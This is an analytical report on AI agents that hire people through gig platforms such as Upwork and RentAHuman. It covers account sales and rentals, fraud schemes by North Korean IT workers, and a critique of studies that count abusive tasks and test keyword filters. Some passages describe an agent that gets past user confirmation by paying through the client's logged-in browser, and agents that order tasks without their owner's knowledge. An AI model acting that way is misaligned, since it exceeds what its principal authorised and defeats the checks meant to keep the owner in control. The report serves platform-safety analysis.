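The terms of the invited test suggest more clearly that Upwork's server could not reliably refuse a job post that the user hadn't confirmed. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) describes three tiers of action: reading, which needed no confirmation; actions that the agent drafted and the user confirmed, including posting a job; and binding actions involving contracts or money, for which the user had to authenticate on Upwork. The user was also liable if the agent carried out a middle-tier action without confirmation. Upwork would have had little need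 for that clause if its server could reliably block such actions. This isn't proof, since lawyers also provide for unlikely events, but it fits the way MCP works.

The payment step has its own weakness, because many agents that can use MCP can also operate a browser. If the client has stayed logged in to Upwork on that browser, the agent can follow the link that Claude gave her, press the button and fund the milestone. Upwork would see an ordinary payment from the client's own session. Upwork could make this much harder by asking for a fresh code from her phone, unless the agent could also read her messages. The test terms required users to authenticate on a logged-in Upwork page, but it is unclear whether that meant proving their identity again when they paid.

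### Who is responsible for what the agent does

The test terms made the user responsible for everything her agent did, as if she had done it herself. She could withdraw its access at any time through a settings page. A July revision reorganised the terms but, according to ConductAtlas, did not change their substance. The test terms applied only until a user accepted replacements, so the terms since the August launch may differ.

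ConductAtlas' *MCP Beta user liability capped at $10* quotes a clause that limited Upwork's total liability to each participant in the test to $10, as far as the law allowed. The cap applied only to claims by participants, so it didn't settle what Upwork might owe a freelancer who got hurt, or one of the 40 firms if it later paid a fake invoice.

The AI companies don't accept responsibility either. In *Indeed*, the job site's entry in its connector directory, Anthropic tells users to connect only to developers they trust, because it doesn't control which tools developers offer and can't verify that those tools won't change. Adobe tells Workfront customers that they and their AI provider are responsible for what the agent does. Making the account holder answer for her agent is fair in most cases, because she chose it and can switch it off. It also gives her a reason to read the drafts, though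 it does no more to deter a misaligned agent than having her name on the account does.

The test terms also required a standard label on any job post, message or invitation that an agent drafted and another user would see. The label had to disclose that an agent drafted the text, and the person using the agent could not remove the label or pass the text off as human work. A freelancer reading the invoice job would have learned from the label that an agent wrote it, which the identity and payment checks would not have shown. Upwork's August announcement and its help pages for Claude and ChatGPT don't mention the label, so it is unclear whether freelancers see one now.

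### What Fiverr, Taskrabbit and Prolific offer

Fiverr also has a connector for Claude. Anthropic's *Connectors and plugins*, a directory of more than 1,100 connectors, describes it only as "Find and hire freelancers" and doesn't list its tools, so it's unclear whether an agent can place an order or only prepare one for the client to pay for. The difference matters more on Fiverr than on Upwork, because an ordinary Fiverr order has no public job post for others to read.

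Prolific's API lets a researcher's own software create and publish studies using a token from her account. It relies on the check Prolific made when it approved her, which for most academics is a check of their email domain. Prolific's ban on in-person activities also covers studies posted through the API, so using the API does not permit an agent to send people on errands.

An AI agent can use Taskrabbit without a connector by opening the booking page in a browser, choosing a Tasker and settling the details in the chat. To Taskrabbit, it will look like a human client. RentAHuman, which was built for agents, is the marketplace where researchers have tried to measure how many tasks come from software.

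### When the platform sees only a middleman

Many requesters reach workers through another company, and some of these companies provide only software. CloudResearch, for example, used access keys from each researcher's Mechanical Turk account to post studies, so Amazon could link each study to the researcher.

A reseller takes orders from its own customers and posts the tasks from its own account. Suppose a market research firm has hired freelancers on Upwork for six years, and a new customer orders a list of people who approve invoices. Upwork sees a client with a verified ID, a good payment history and hundreds of satisfied freelancers, posting a job that market research firms routinely post. This information is accurate, but it doesn't concern the customer who wants the list. Even if Upwork held a video interview, it would be with the firm rather than that customer.

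Upwork's API rules partly prevent this. They allow only personal and internal use, and anyone requesting a key for a client must give the email address of the client's Upwork account. A reseller would therefore have to misdescribe its business to automate it through the API, but it can still post by hand or have an agent post through MCP. Amazon banned posting for third parties without Amazon's consent, which was a clearer rule but no easier to enforce.

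Hiring through a middleman can also be safer. A research firm usually signs a contract with its customer, sends invoices to a real address and talks to someone about what the study is for. If it turns away customers who can't explain the purpose, it does more to check purpose than Upwork, Fiverr or Taskrabbit do. But if the firm accepts orders through its own API without asking what they are for, an AI agent could order from the firm, which would then hire through the platform, and each company would have checked only its direct customer's account. An investigator who started from the worker would need records from both companies to identify the agent's principal.

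The AI application is also a middleman, and it may hold the best evidence of a task's purpose. Upwork advertises that an agent can use "the full context of the work under way" when it posts a job, but most of that context stays in the conversation, and Upwork receives the finished post. If a client tells her assistant that she plans to send the 40 firms invoices that look like their usual suppliers', the company that runs the assistant could detect this and refuse to help, while Upwork would see a routine request for business contacts. The company can do this only if the conversation passes through its systems. A client can instead download an open-weight model, run it on her own computer, and connect it to Upwork with any software that supports MCP, in which case no AI company sees the conversation.

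## Sold, rented and stolen accounts

An API key or an MCP token depends on checks that the account passed earlier, and anyone who gets hold of the account benefits from those checks. For example, a woman might open a client account on Upwork in 2020, show her passport, spend $30,000 there over the next few years and get good reviews from her freelancers. If she closes her business in 2026 and sells the login to a stranger, Upwork's records about her will still be accurate, but they won't describe the person who posts the next job.

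Upwork calls the sharing, leasing or sale of an account "paid and leased account fraud" and bans it. An account holder who takes part may lose the account and be liable to the victims of whatever the other person does with it. Amazon Mechanical Turk also put the risk on its users, warning that they could lose their prepaid credit "with no recourse" because of fraudulent transactions.

### Who is named and who is acting

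Someone other than the registered holder can gain use of an account through sale, rental, fronting or takeover. A seller gives up the account permanently. Someone who rents out her account keeps it but lets another person use it for a fee or a share of the earnings. A front holds an account in her own name so that somebody else can use it, and she appears when the platform checks her identity. In a takeover, someone gets into the account without the holder's permission.

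| How the account changes hands | What stays true | What becomes false | Does the holder know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | The named person passed the checks and built the history | That she still uses the account | Yes |
| Rental or lending | The named person passed the checks and still holds the account | That she is the one using it | Yes |
| Fronting | The named person passed the checks and can pass them again | That she decides what the account does | Usually, though perhaps not whom she is fronting for |
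| Takeover | The named person passed the checks and built the history | That she is the one using it | Not until she notices |

When an account is sold, rented or stolen, the name on file still matches the original identity document, so a platform that checks the document again will find nothing wrong. It has to find out who is using the account now. The victim of a takeover will usually help, because she wants her account back. A seller has no reason to help, and someone fronting for the new user will try to hide the change.

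Criminals also open accounts in the stolen names of real people, who may never have heard of the platform. The platform's record of who is using the account is false from the first day.

An AI agent can be the new user in any of these cases. A client who connects her own agent through Upwork's MCP server hasn't transferred her account, because the agent still acts for her. If she lets a stranger connect his agent to her account, she has transferred it. Upwork receives a valid token for her account in both situations.

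### Why an old requester account earns more trust

Freelancers judge clients largely by their account history. Upwork advises freelancers to check a client's previous activity and spending if the client wants to hire within the hour or the same day. This advice is sensible against a scammer with a new account, but it works badly against one who has acquired an old account, because someone else built up that history.

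Platforms are also likely to be more lenient with old accounts. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, explain that online services disable new accounts on weak early signs of misbehaviour but require much stronger signs for older ones. This is reasonable, since an old account is more likely to belong to a real customer. Upwork doesn't publish how an account's age affects its risk scores, but six years of paid invoices probably count in an account's favour.

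The woman's $30,000 in spending also meets the spending requirement for an Upwork API key. A stranger who bought the account would meet that requirement immediately, and might meet the others too if Upwork didn't repeat the ID check.

### What accounts have cost

The study by Thomas and colleagues is still one of the most thorough on the trade in accounts. With Twitter's permission, they bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013, at a median price of four cents each. Merchants delivered 70 percent of orders within a day. Twelve of the merchants advertised on freelance sites, so gig platforms were also a place to buy accounts.

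These merchants had registered the accounts in bulk with software, so they had never belonged to real users. Age was still a selling point, and merchants typically kept accounts for about a month before selling them. One sold accounts that were nearly a year old. Twitter eventually suspended only 8 percent of the purchased accounts that stayed dormant, because its systems mostly checked for abuse and those accounts hadn't been used for any.

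The researchers then worked out how to recognise each merchant's accounts, and Twitter disabled 95 percent of them. When the researchers ordered more accounts immediately afterwards, 90 percent were already suspended on arrival. Two weeks later the figure had fallen to 54 percent, because the merchants had lost their stock but could still create new accounts.

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what sellers charge to get a new account past a text-message check on more than 500 platforms, rather than what they charge for a finished account. According to the index's *Methodology*, its makers found 17 vendors and chose several whose prices and stock they could track. They gave more weight to prices at which more verifications were available.

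Over the year to July 2025, the average price of SMS verification for a fake account was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the UK, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. When they tested the sellers, attempts to verify US Facebook accounts worked 21 percent of the time with one big provider and more than 90 percent with another.

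At 26 cents, passing a phone check adds about 1 percent to the cost of a $25 errand. That may discourage a spammer who needs a million accounts, but it would hardly discourage a requester who needs only one. The index doesn't cover the price of accounts with a verified ID, a working card or a good history.

Those accounts seem to cost far more. Comparitech, a commercial site that reviews security products, looked at advertisements for verified Upwork freelancer accounts in 2019 and found that the average asking price could exceed $1,300. That is 5,000 times the later US price of a phone check. The comparison is rough, since sellers may not get what they ask and a freelancer's account also gives the buyer access to well-paid work. But it suggests that an ID check, together with a work history, is a much bigger obstacle than a check by text message.

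People also sell social media accounts that have an established reputation. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined accounts for sale from five platforms and found that they had a median of more than 7,000 followers and that 669 were verified.

Buyers also take a risk. A reporter for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* paid $100 for a data worker's account, was asked for another $50, and never received the account. Someone else logged in to a tenth of the accounts that Thomas and colleagues had bought, and merchants resold 6 percent of them to other customers. An account that has changed hands once may therefore have several users, making it even harder to tell who posted a particular task.

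### North Korean workers behind other people's names

Most evidence about transferred gig accounts concerns workers, and the best documented cases involve North Korea. According to *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022), published by the US State Department, Treasury and FBI, the country has thousands of IT workers who take remote jobs to earn money for the government, including its weapons programmes. Sanctions prevent them from working openly for American companies, so they use other people's accounts. Some account holders sell their account details, and others rent their accounts to the workers.

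In February 2026 a US court sentenced Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, to five years in prison for supplying such workers with identities. The US Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* reports that he managed as many as 871 identities, and that workers used stolen ones to get hired on freelance platforms based in California and Pennsylvania. They found work at 40 US companies. CyberScoop counts more than 2,500 fraudulent accounts, but that includes payment, email and social media accounts as well as freelance ones.

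These figures come only from schemes that failed and came to prosecutors' attention, so they can't show what share of freelance accounts have changed hands. The practice can continue for years. Didenko's customers started using the identities in 2021, and the government didn't seize his website until May 2024.

Some North Korean IT workers use accounts that other people have opened under their real names. Heiner, in *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters*, examined messages and files that North Korean workers had left online. The workers recruited people in Ukraine, the Philippines and elsewhere to open Upwork accounts, pass the identity check in person and hand over control. The account holder typically kept 20 percent of the earnings. Heiner believes this became common in 2024. Some account holders may not have known whom they were helping.

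Account sharing isn't always malicious. AlgorithmWatch's reporters heard about families who take turns on one account, and about delivery riders who lend theirs to undocumented migrants, sometimes for free. Workers in Kenya told the reporters they used accounts from richer countries because the same tasks paid more there. A platform that cracks down on sharing will catch the North Koreans but also people like these, who may outnumber them.

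### Evidence about requester accounts

Nobody seems to have measured a market in requester accounts, but there are a few signs of misuse on that side.

Gerut (2025), in *North Korean operative reveals the inner workings of the IT scam*, interviewed a former North Korean IT worker who goes by Kim Ji-min. He said he had posed as a client on Upwork, Freelancer.com and other sites, posted projects, and negotiated with the developers who responded until he had access to their accounts. He then worked under their names. His account is hard to confirm, but it fits what platforms require of freelancers and clients, because he needed a verified identity to work as a freelancer and could look for one while posing as a client.

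The 2022 guidance also describes how a worker can use a fake client account to hire himself and leave himself a good review. It tells platforms to look for a client and a developer who use the same PayPal account, and for a client who gives high ratings to several developers in a short time. The same method can fake a client's history, since the payments between the two accounts are real even though no work is done.

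At least one plausible report also describes an account takeover. In *New Type of Very Elaborate Scam!*, a post on Upwork's community forum, a freelancer describes a client in the United States with many reviews and more than $10,000 in spending. After four days of interviews, the client asked the freelancer to open several cloud computing accounts with the freelancer's own card, then asked for the passwords. The freelancer, who had done almost everything Upwork advises, found that another company had bought the business. The freelancer concluded that someone had got into the client's abandoned Upwork account, though this is a guess.

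There may be no visible market for requester accounts because few people need to buy one when they can open one with a phone number. It is also possible, but less likely, that nobody has looked for such a market. Freelancers face stricter checks, and their accounts earn money, so a buyer can recover the price. If platforms demanded an ID from every requester, dishonest requesters would have a reason to buy, rent or borrow accounts too. Requesters can also pay workers to open accounts, as some have done through listings on RentAHuman.

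Stricter checks are still useful because they raise the price of an account. But a platform gets less from the money it spends on first-time checks if it never checks the account again.

### Looking again, and what it costs honest users

The obvious defence is to repeat the ID and selfie check, as Upwork periodically does with freelancers. According to Upwork's *How to verify your identity with a government ID*, freelancers also need a bill or bank statement from the past six months with a matching name and address. Upwork says it can usually finish the check within minutes, though a review may take up to two days.

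A repeat check with a live face should catch someone who has bought an account outright, because the original holder is no longer available to help. It works less well against rental, since the holder can return briefly to pass the check. The checks are harder on honest users with unusual circumstances. Upwork accepts tax records from people who travel constantly and United Nations documents from refugees, but each exception takes longer to check than a passport with a matching address. A check in the middle of a project may also prevent anyone from working for a client until she finds proof of address, such as her last electricity bill.

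Platforms can check devices and locations without asking the user for anything. The 2022 guidance recommends looking for logins from several countries within a short time, many accounts sharing one connection, and sessions that last a day or longer. In one case Heiner describes, Upwork blocked an account after at least 19 hours of activity. These signals are useful against takeovers, but they also flag business travellers and people in shared offices. An honest client's AI agent may look even more suspicious, since it could log in from a distant data centre and work all night. Upwork can avoid some of these false alarms by treating its official MCP connection separately from ordinary logins.

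Platforms can also match names with payment details. The FBI (2025) advises companies to compare the payment accounts of their remote workers and to watch for people who change theirs often. For requesters, this check is useful when a client adds a new card. Someone who buys an old client account will probably have to add one, and the name on it may not match the name on file. Honest clients also cause mismatches when they pay with an employer's or husband's card, or marry and change their names, so a mismatch is better grounds for questioning a client than for closing the account.

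A platform could also limit what an account can do after a change. If a client's password, phone and card all change in the same week, it could let her finish current jobs but hold new ones for three days. This would give the victim of a takeover time to notice. It would do less to prevent account sales, because a buyer can wait, and the merchants in the Twitter study were used to waiting for a month. The hold would also delay people who have just lost a phone and may have a good reason to need help quickly.

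Stronger logins also help prevent account theft. Ofcom's *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity*, based on expert interviews, covers advertisers, who resemble requesters in that they pay a platform to reach strangers. It concludes that account verification and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone, can greatly reduce unauthorised access but cause some inconvenience. Holders who sell or rent out their accounts can still get around multi-factor authentication by sharing the code.

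### The holder who answers every check

All these defences work less well when the real account holder cooperates. In November 2025 three American men pleaded guilty to lending their identities to overseas IT workers between 2019 and 2022. According to the US Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue*, they helped the workers pass employers' vetting, and two of them went to drug tests on the workers' behalf. These were ordinary jobs with more demanding checks than a gig platform makes.

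One of the men, a US Army soldier, received at least $51,397, and the other two received at least $3,450 and $4,500. Together, these amounts are less than 5 percent of the $1.28 million that the employers paid in salaries.

Someone could do the same for an AI agent by opening a client account, showing her own passport, taking a selfie whenever the platform required one, and leaving everything else to the agent. She might be a front, paid by a stranger who owns the agent, or an ordinary customer whose own agent orders logos for her shop. The identity checks would not distinguish between these cases, because she would show her own face and passport in both.

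Repeat checks still have some value here because each account needs a cooperative person, which makes it harder to run thousands of accounts and gives the police someone to question. The guilty pleas may also deter people who know they are fronting for a criminal. But the honest principal of a misaligned agent will take the selfie promptly, which will renew the platform's trust in an agent that is ordering things without her knowledge.

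A platform could make that check more useful by showing her the account's recent jobs when she takes the selfie and asking whether she ordered them. The shop owner whose agent had sent a stranger to the post office could then say no, though a paid front would still say yes to everything.

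## What was measured on RentAHuman, a marketplace open to AI agents

An AI agent can open its own account on RentAHuman instead of using a person's. RentAHuman publishes a software package that connects agents to the site over MCP, and Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, a catalogue entry for the package, reproduces its instructions. By May 2026, an agent could register with a name and an email address and immediately receive an API key. A person could instead link the agent to their own account by entering a short code on the website. Registering an agent directly requires less information than signing up as a requester on Upwork or Fiverr, which both usually ask for a phone number.

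Each installation of the package also creates a pair of cryptographic keys and derives the agent's ID from one of them. RentAHuman calls such an ID impossible to impersonate, which is fair in the narrow sense that only the holder of the secret key can use it. But the key isn't tied to a particular person, and an agent can create a new identity with a single command.

In one example from the instructions, an agent offers $35 to someone with a valid ID who will collect a package from the post office. The request has a title, a description, a price, an estimate of the hours and a self-reported label for the type of agent. It has no field for why the agent wants the package.

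### Paying, and the $10 badge

After posting, the agent can read the applications and accept one, or it can search the profiles and hire someone directly. For a direct hire, a standard account gets a link to a Stripe payment page, and RentAHuman holds the money in escrow. Enterprise accounts pay after they confirm the work is done. In one example in the instructions, the worker gets paid automatically two days after the deadline if the requester does nothing. Opening a dispute freezes the money until staff review the case.

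As on Upwork, an agent that can operate a browser and has a card number might get through the payment page by itself. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes software paying workers from its own digital wallet, and API Evangelist (2026), a directory that profiles APIs, lists cards and a stablecoin among the ways to fund escrow. The wallet has spending controls, but API Evangelist also lists an API command for changing them, so they may not restrain an agent whose key can use that command. Sazabi, whose own AI agent can connect to RentAHuman, warns customers that the key can be used to hire workers and trigger payments. It advises them to keep the connection read-only unless they want the agent to act.

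On its home page in December 2026, RentAHuman told requesters to look at a worker's profile verification before choosing one, but mentioned no check on requesters. An account must be verified in some way before it can create extra API keys, up to ten, but the package's instructions don't explain what this verification involves.

RentAHuman's founders, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, publicly addressed scams in a February interview with Wired, which Wilkins reports on in *Man Letting AI Rent Human Bodies Says Elon Musk Is His Hero*. Liteplo said that users could buy a verification badge for $10 a month, an idea he took from Elon Musk's changes at Twitter. He argued that once people have to pay, "the unit economics of scammers disappears."

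Like the price of a phone check, the fee would deter spammers much more than it would deter a requester who needs only one account. Workers would also learn very little about her from the badge, except that she had paid for it.

### The first weeks on the board

Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* copied early figures from RentAHuman's site, which showed that more than 160,000 people had signed up and 81 AI agents were posting jobs. That is about 2,000 people for every agent.

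Many of these people posted on the job board themselves. Wilkins found a Swiss architect advertising his services, a music producer offering to mix songs for $30 an hour, and someone who wrote only "I do anything" (*Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work*). These posts used the same form as the tasks, so a count of posts from February includes some that offered no work.

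The site's own count was misleading for a different reason. Within about a week of the launch, the site displayed more than 11,000 "bounties", its word for posted tasks. When Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every public record on 20 February, they got 303. But one bounty can hire up to 500 people, and the 303 records offered 12,049 places in total, exactly the number of bounties shown on the home page that day. RentAHuman was almost certainly counting places, so one request for 500 Instagram followers would have added 500 to the total.

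Wired reporter Reece Rogers tried for two days to earn money on the site and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He asked for only $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him, so he applied for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. For another job, putting up flyers at 50 cents each, he took a taxi to a meeting point that changed on the way, then learned the flyers weren't ready. Every job he tried turned out to be advertising for AI start-ups.

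### One task in three came through software

Mehta and Deshkumar could tell how each of the 303 tasks had reached the site because requester IDs start differently for the website, API keys and MCP. They counted 204 tasks from the website, 52 from API keys and 47 from MCP. The last two groups total 99 tasks, or 32.7 percent.

The paper calls its count of 99 tasks a lower bound, since an agent that operates a browser would count as a website user. That is true of tasks posted by software but not of tasks posted by autonomous agents, because a person can write a job herself and send it with a script, or tell Claude exactly what to post. The number of tasks that an agent thought of could be higher than 99 or much lower.

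The share also depends on a few enthusiasts. The 99 tasks came from 28 IDs, and the five busiest posted 49 of them. More than half of the 303 tasks dated from 5 to 9 February, when people were trying out a site that was in the news. After that, the share from software fell to 24.3 percent, so it must have been about 39 percent in those first days. But if the architect and others like him mostly used the website, removing their advertisements would raise the share.

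The finding about labels is more reliable. Each record had a field for the type of requester, which read "human" in 300 of the 303 records, "other" in two and "founder" in one. Mehta and Deshkumar report that all 99 tasks from software were labeled "human". This can't be quite right, since they also describe an account called OmegaAI Bot that used an API key and was labeled "other", but a few exceptions make no practical difference. Workers could not have used the label to tell which tasks had come through software, even though RentAHuman had this information in its own records.

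### Bursts, templates and return addresses

To show that software was more than a delivery method, Mehta and Deshkumar looked for three signs that nobody was typing.

The median time between posts was 240 seconds for tasks sent by API or MCP, and 2,021 seconds for tasks from the website. The busiest MCP account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Few people write a job description in 28 seconds, but someone could have pasted in 20 prepared ones, or spent an hour discussing them with Claude and then told it to post them all. On the website, 34 tasks were also posted less than a minute after the one before.

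A comparison of post titles found 55 clusters of near-duplicates, including repeated requests from single API keys for phone calls and photographs. This is the weakest of the signs, because a person hiring in ten cities would also reuse the same wording, as would anyone copying a successful post.

The last sign is a web address where a program can collect the answers. Of the 33 tasks that contained outside links, 13 came through software. One of these belonged to GroundAssist, an automated system that paid people to phone a public institution, confirm its opening hours and submit the number dialled, the time of the call and the hours to a web address. The answers seem to have gone straight into a program.

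Some of GroundAssist's addresses, however, were the one every computer uses for itself. A worker who followed such a link would have sent the library's opening hours to her own laptop, so the automatic loop couldn't have worked as written for those posts. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign of automation, and they are probably right, because a person reading the post would likely spot the mistake. But it also suggests that GroundAssist was a developer's half-finished test.

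### Six classes of abuse

Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 tasks separately, marked those relevant to security, and then sorted these into classes. The prices below are medians for one worker.

| Class | Tasks | Price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photograph a glacier with location data attached |
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create Gmail and Google Voice accounts, with places for up to 100 workers |
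| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with places for 500 workers |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through the requester's link and pass its identity check |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews and daily meetings as somebody else |
| One-time passcodes | 1 | $60 | Help with passcodes; telecoms skills wanted |

The $25 that the study's abstract gives as the median price of abuse is the median for the whole board, excluding two joke posts priced at about a million dollars. Thirty of the 35 tasks in the table belong to classes with a median price of $13 or less, so the typical abusive task was probably cheaper than the typical legitimate one.

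The largest class is also the most doubtful. Seven of its twelve tasks are GroundAssist's phone calls. Such calls could help somebody prepare a fraud, but the text doesn't show that anyone intended this. In another task, an MCP agent asked for someone to meet a man at the door of a Barcelona venue at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. A task that is more worrying on its face asked a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact in person.

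The other five classes contain 23 tasks, or 7.6 percent of the board, and most openly asked for things that Upwork or Fiverr would refuse. The 7.6 percent figure is a better estimate of visible abuse than a total that includes the library. One of the requests for Gmail accounts drew 87 applications and the passcode job drew 79, though some applicants may not have understood what they were applying for.

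Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that moderation was absent. They may be right, since requests for 100 accounts with shared passwords were still listed. But the site's API returned only tasks that nobody had deleted or hidden, so a single download wouldn't have shown any worse tasks that moderators had removed.

The two readers agreed less than their published kappa of 0.86 implies. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement.) They disagreed on 24 of the 303 tasks in the first round, so kappa can't be higher than about 0.84 however the labels were distributed. If roughly 51 tasks were relevant, it is about 0.72. That is still decent agreement, but it makes the labels less certain.

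### Was any agent acting against its principal?

The evidence of dishonest people is fairly direct. Requesters asked for accounts in bulk and for a stand-in at job interviews with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign of a hijacked agent. They describe misaligned agents as "partially observed", which seems too strong.

The paper's main example is an account called "Cursor Agent", after the coding tool. It posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor, and the paper suggests that the developer may not have known. The records contain nothing about what she wanted, so it is also possible that she asked for help and approved every post. The same information is missing for the paper's other example, the Barcelona delivery.

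An agent called "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, in a post that included exact dimensions and the words "I need a body". Thirty-one people applied. The agent may have decided by itself to buy a body, or a person could have produced the post as a joke with one prompt. Researchers would need the agent's instructions or an interview with its owner to know which, and a public job board provides neither.

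### The seven screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple rules, based on keywords and numerical thresholds, and ran them on the 303 tasks. A task could break several rules.

| What the rule looks for | Tasks flagged | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Words about creating accounts | 8 | 8 |
| Shared passwords | 4 | 4 |
| Contact or payment outside the platform | 18 | 18 |
| One-time passcodes | 1 | 1 |
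| Confidentiality or impersonation | 2 | 2 |
| Many places at a low price | 35 | 34 |
| Paid follows on social media | 5 | 5 |
| At least one of the above | 52 | 51 |

Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the filter's rules after they had finished labelling the 303 tasks, then scored the rules on those same tasks. One mistake in 52 is therefore less impressive than it would be on new tasks. They argue that writing the rules last prevented circularity. It did keep the rules from influencing most of the labels, but it also let them fit the rules to the labels, since anyone who already knows which eight posts ask for new accounts can find words that match those eight.

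The rules also influenced the human judgments. After the rules flagged two tasks that one reader had thought borderline, the researchers looked at both again, decided they were relevant, and counted the flags as correct. They also didn't count flags on obvious tests and spam as false alarms, though somebody on a real platform would have to deal with those flags too.

The totals don't match either. The six classes contain 35 tasks, or 33 if the two that belonged to two classes were counted twice, but the rules correctly flagged 51. Under the study's method, every relevant task should have gone into a class. The rule about many places at a low price has 34 correct flags, but at most 30 of the classified tasks could match it, because the interview and passcode jobs each had one place. Perhaps the researchers treated some cheap mass tasks as abusive without giving them a class. They don't explain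 the difference, and readers can't check it because the raw data isn't public.

A later study, YeckehZaare's *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), gives some idea of how well keyword rules work on this site. It used hand-written rules to find what proof each task demanded from workers, and compared the results for 779 tasks with labels from people who hadn't seen the rules' matches. The rules caught 258 of the 289 requests for photographs, but also flagged 129 tasks that didn't ask for any. They caught only 25 of the 241 tasks that required workers to identify themselves. The results show how much the wording varies, but they don't directly test Mehta and Deshkumar's rules, which look for abuse rather than demands for proof.

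Mehta and Deshkumar accept that a careful requester could get past their rules by rewording a post, keeping the conversation on the platform or splitting one large task into several small ones. They present the rules as a minimum, which seems right, because a site with no filter would catch some crude fraud with them on the first day. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, calls for filters that can judge a combination of harmless-looking steps, which is much harder. None of the seven rules compares one task with another.

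### What Mehta and Deshkumar recommend

Mehta and Deshkumar want RentAHuman to limit how fast each agent or key can post, and to require a person's approval for tasks above a certain price or number of places, or in risky categories. They would add trained classifiers to the seven rules. They also want the companies that make MCP software to block high-risk hiring until a person approves it.

A limit on posting speed would have slowed the account that posted every 28 seconds. It would need to apply to all of an owner's identities combined, because an agent that can create identities with a command could otherwise spread its posts among them. A price threshold would have missed most of the tasks in the six classes because their prices were low. A threshold on the number of places would have caught the request for 500 followers, but not the search for the person in San Francisco.

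The proposals for workers look easier to carry out. RentAHuman would show whether a task came from the website, the API or MCP, which it already records, and warn workers about risky types of task. Once people had applied for a task, the requester could not close it without paying them or formally rejecting them.

### A second count in May

On 31 May 2026, nearly four months after RentAHuman launched, YeckehZaare collected 981 listings, all but one of them from that site. Two people read each listing, and a third settled disagreements. They removed about a fifth of the listings because they were promotional posts, offers of services or posts that asked nobody to do anything. That left 779 tasks.

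| | 20 February | 31 May |
|---|---|---|
| Listings collected | 303 | 981 |
| Listings used for the figures below | All 303 | 779 |
| Labelled human | 300 | 676 |
| Labelled agent or bot | None | 72, including one from another site |
| Sent by API or MCP | 99 | Not measured |
| Cancelled | 50 | 404 |

The two studies counted agents differently, so the drop in the table from a third of the board to 9 percent doesn't show that agents' share fell. In February the researchers identified agents by channel, and counting by label would have found none. The May count used the label, which some requesters had by then, either because they chose it or because RentAHuman assigned it. YeckehZaare warns that nobody had verified these labels and that they don't show who designed or controlled a task.

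Agent activity was concentrated in May as well. The 71 agent listings on RentAHuman appeared under 19 names, and one name accounted for about half of them. That name also appeared on 13 listings labelled "human". It might belong to one requester who posts both kinds of listing, or to several who picked the same name.

The tasks involved the physical world more than the February figures suggest. Mehta and Deshkumar reported that 91.7 percent of tasks allowed remote work, and counted 14 that required somebody to be present. (They give the 14 as 8.3 percent of the total, but it is less than 5 percent.) In May, 48.5 percent of tasks required some action in the physical world. Requesters may have moved towards the errands that the site advertises, or many may have left the "remote" option on in February.

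In May, 75 percent of agent listings required physical action, compared with 44.7 percent of human listings. YeckehZaare treats such differences as hypotheses. Thirty of the 72 agent listings were for research fieldwork, and so few requesters posted agent listings that one busy requester could account for the whole gap. If the gap held up, it would mean that agents mostly hire people for what software can't do.

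In 30.9 percent of the tasks, requesters asked workers for something that identified them. A worker could therefore have to prove her identity to a requester who had registered with a name and an email address.

### How many tasks ended in paid work

This cannot be determined from either study. Mehta and Deshkumar state that 295 of the 303 tasks were at least partly filled, but that must be a mistake, because only 85 tasks had a status of assigned, completed or partially filled. The 295 seems to be the number of places filled, but even that is hard to reconcile with their fill rate of 0.8 percent, which would mean about 96 of the 12,049 places. They give the number of applications as 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in a table. The table's columns add up, so the lower number is probably correct.

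Requesters had marked 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of these showed no filled positions. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters were getting work out of applicants and then closing the task without hiring anyone. One of them tested this by applying for a job that involved following an Instagram page. He followed the page and sent a screenshot, but the requester neither accepted his application nor paid him. This shows that it can happen, but it doesn't explain the other 35 tasks, some of which may have been tests, advertisements, or jobs that the two sides arranged elsewhere.

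The risk may have grown since. By May, according to Pkg Stats, an agent could post a task in which people upload photographs, videos or documents without applying first. An agent that requested photographs of ten office entrances might receive them before choosing anyone to pay, depending on when RentAHuman requires the money.

In May, more than half of the tasks on RentAHuman were already cancelled. YeckehZaare doesn't treat these as failures, because a requester may cancel for many reasons. YeckehZaare had no data on submissions or payments, and RentAHuman's rivals had too few listings to supply that data. Human Pages had one listing and GoHireHumans had none, and in August the two sites had four postings in total.

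The number of people hoping for work is much better documented. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) put sign-ups at more than 776,000 in July. On the Y Combinator website, Liteplo reports $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks of the launch but doesn't say where it came from. All of it could have come from 2,000 people paying $10 a month for a badge, without any agent hiring anyone.

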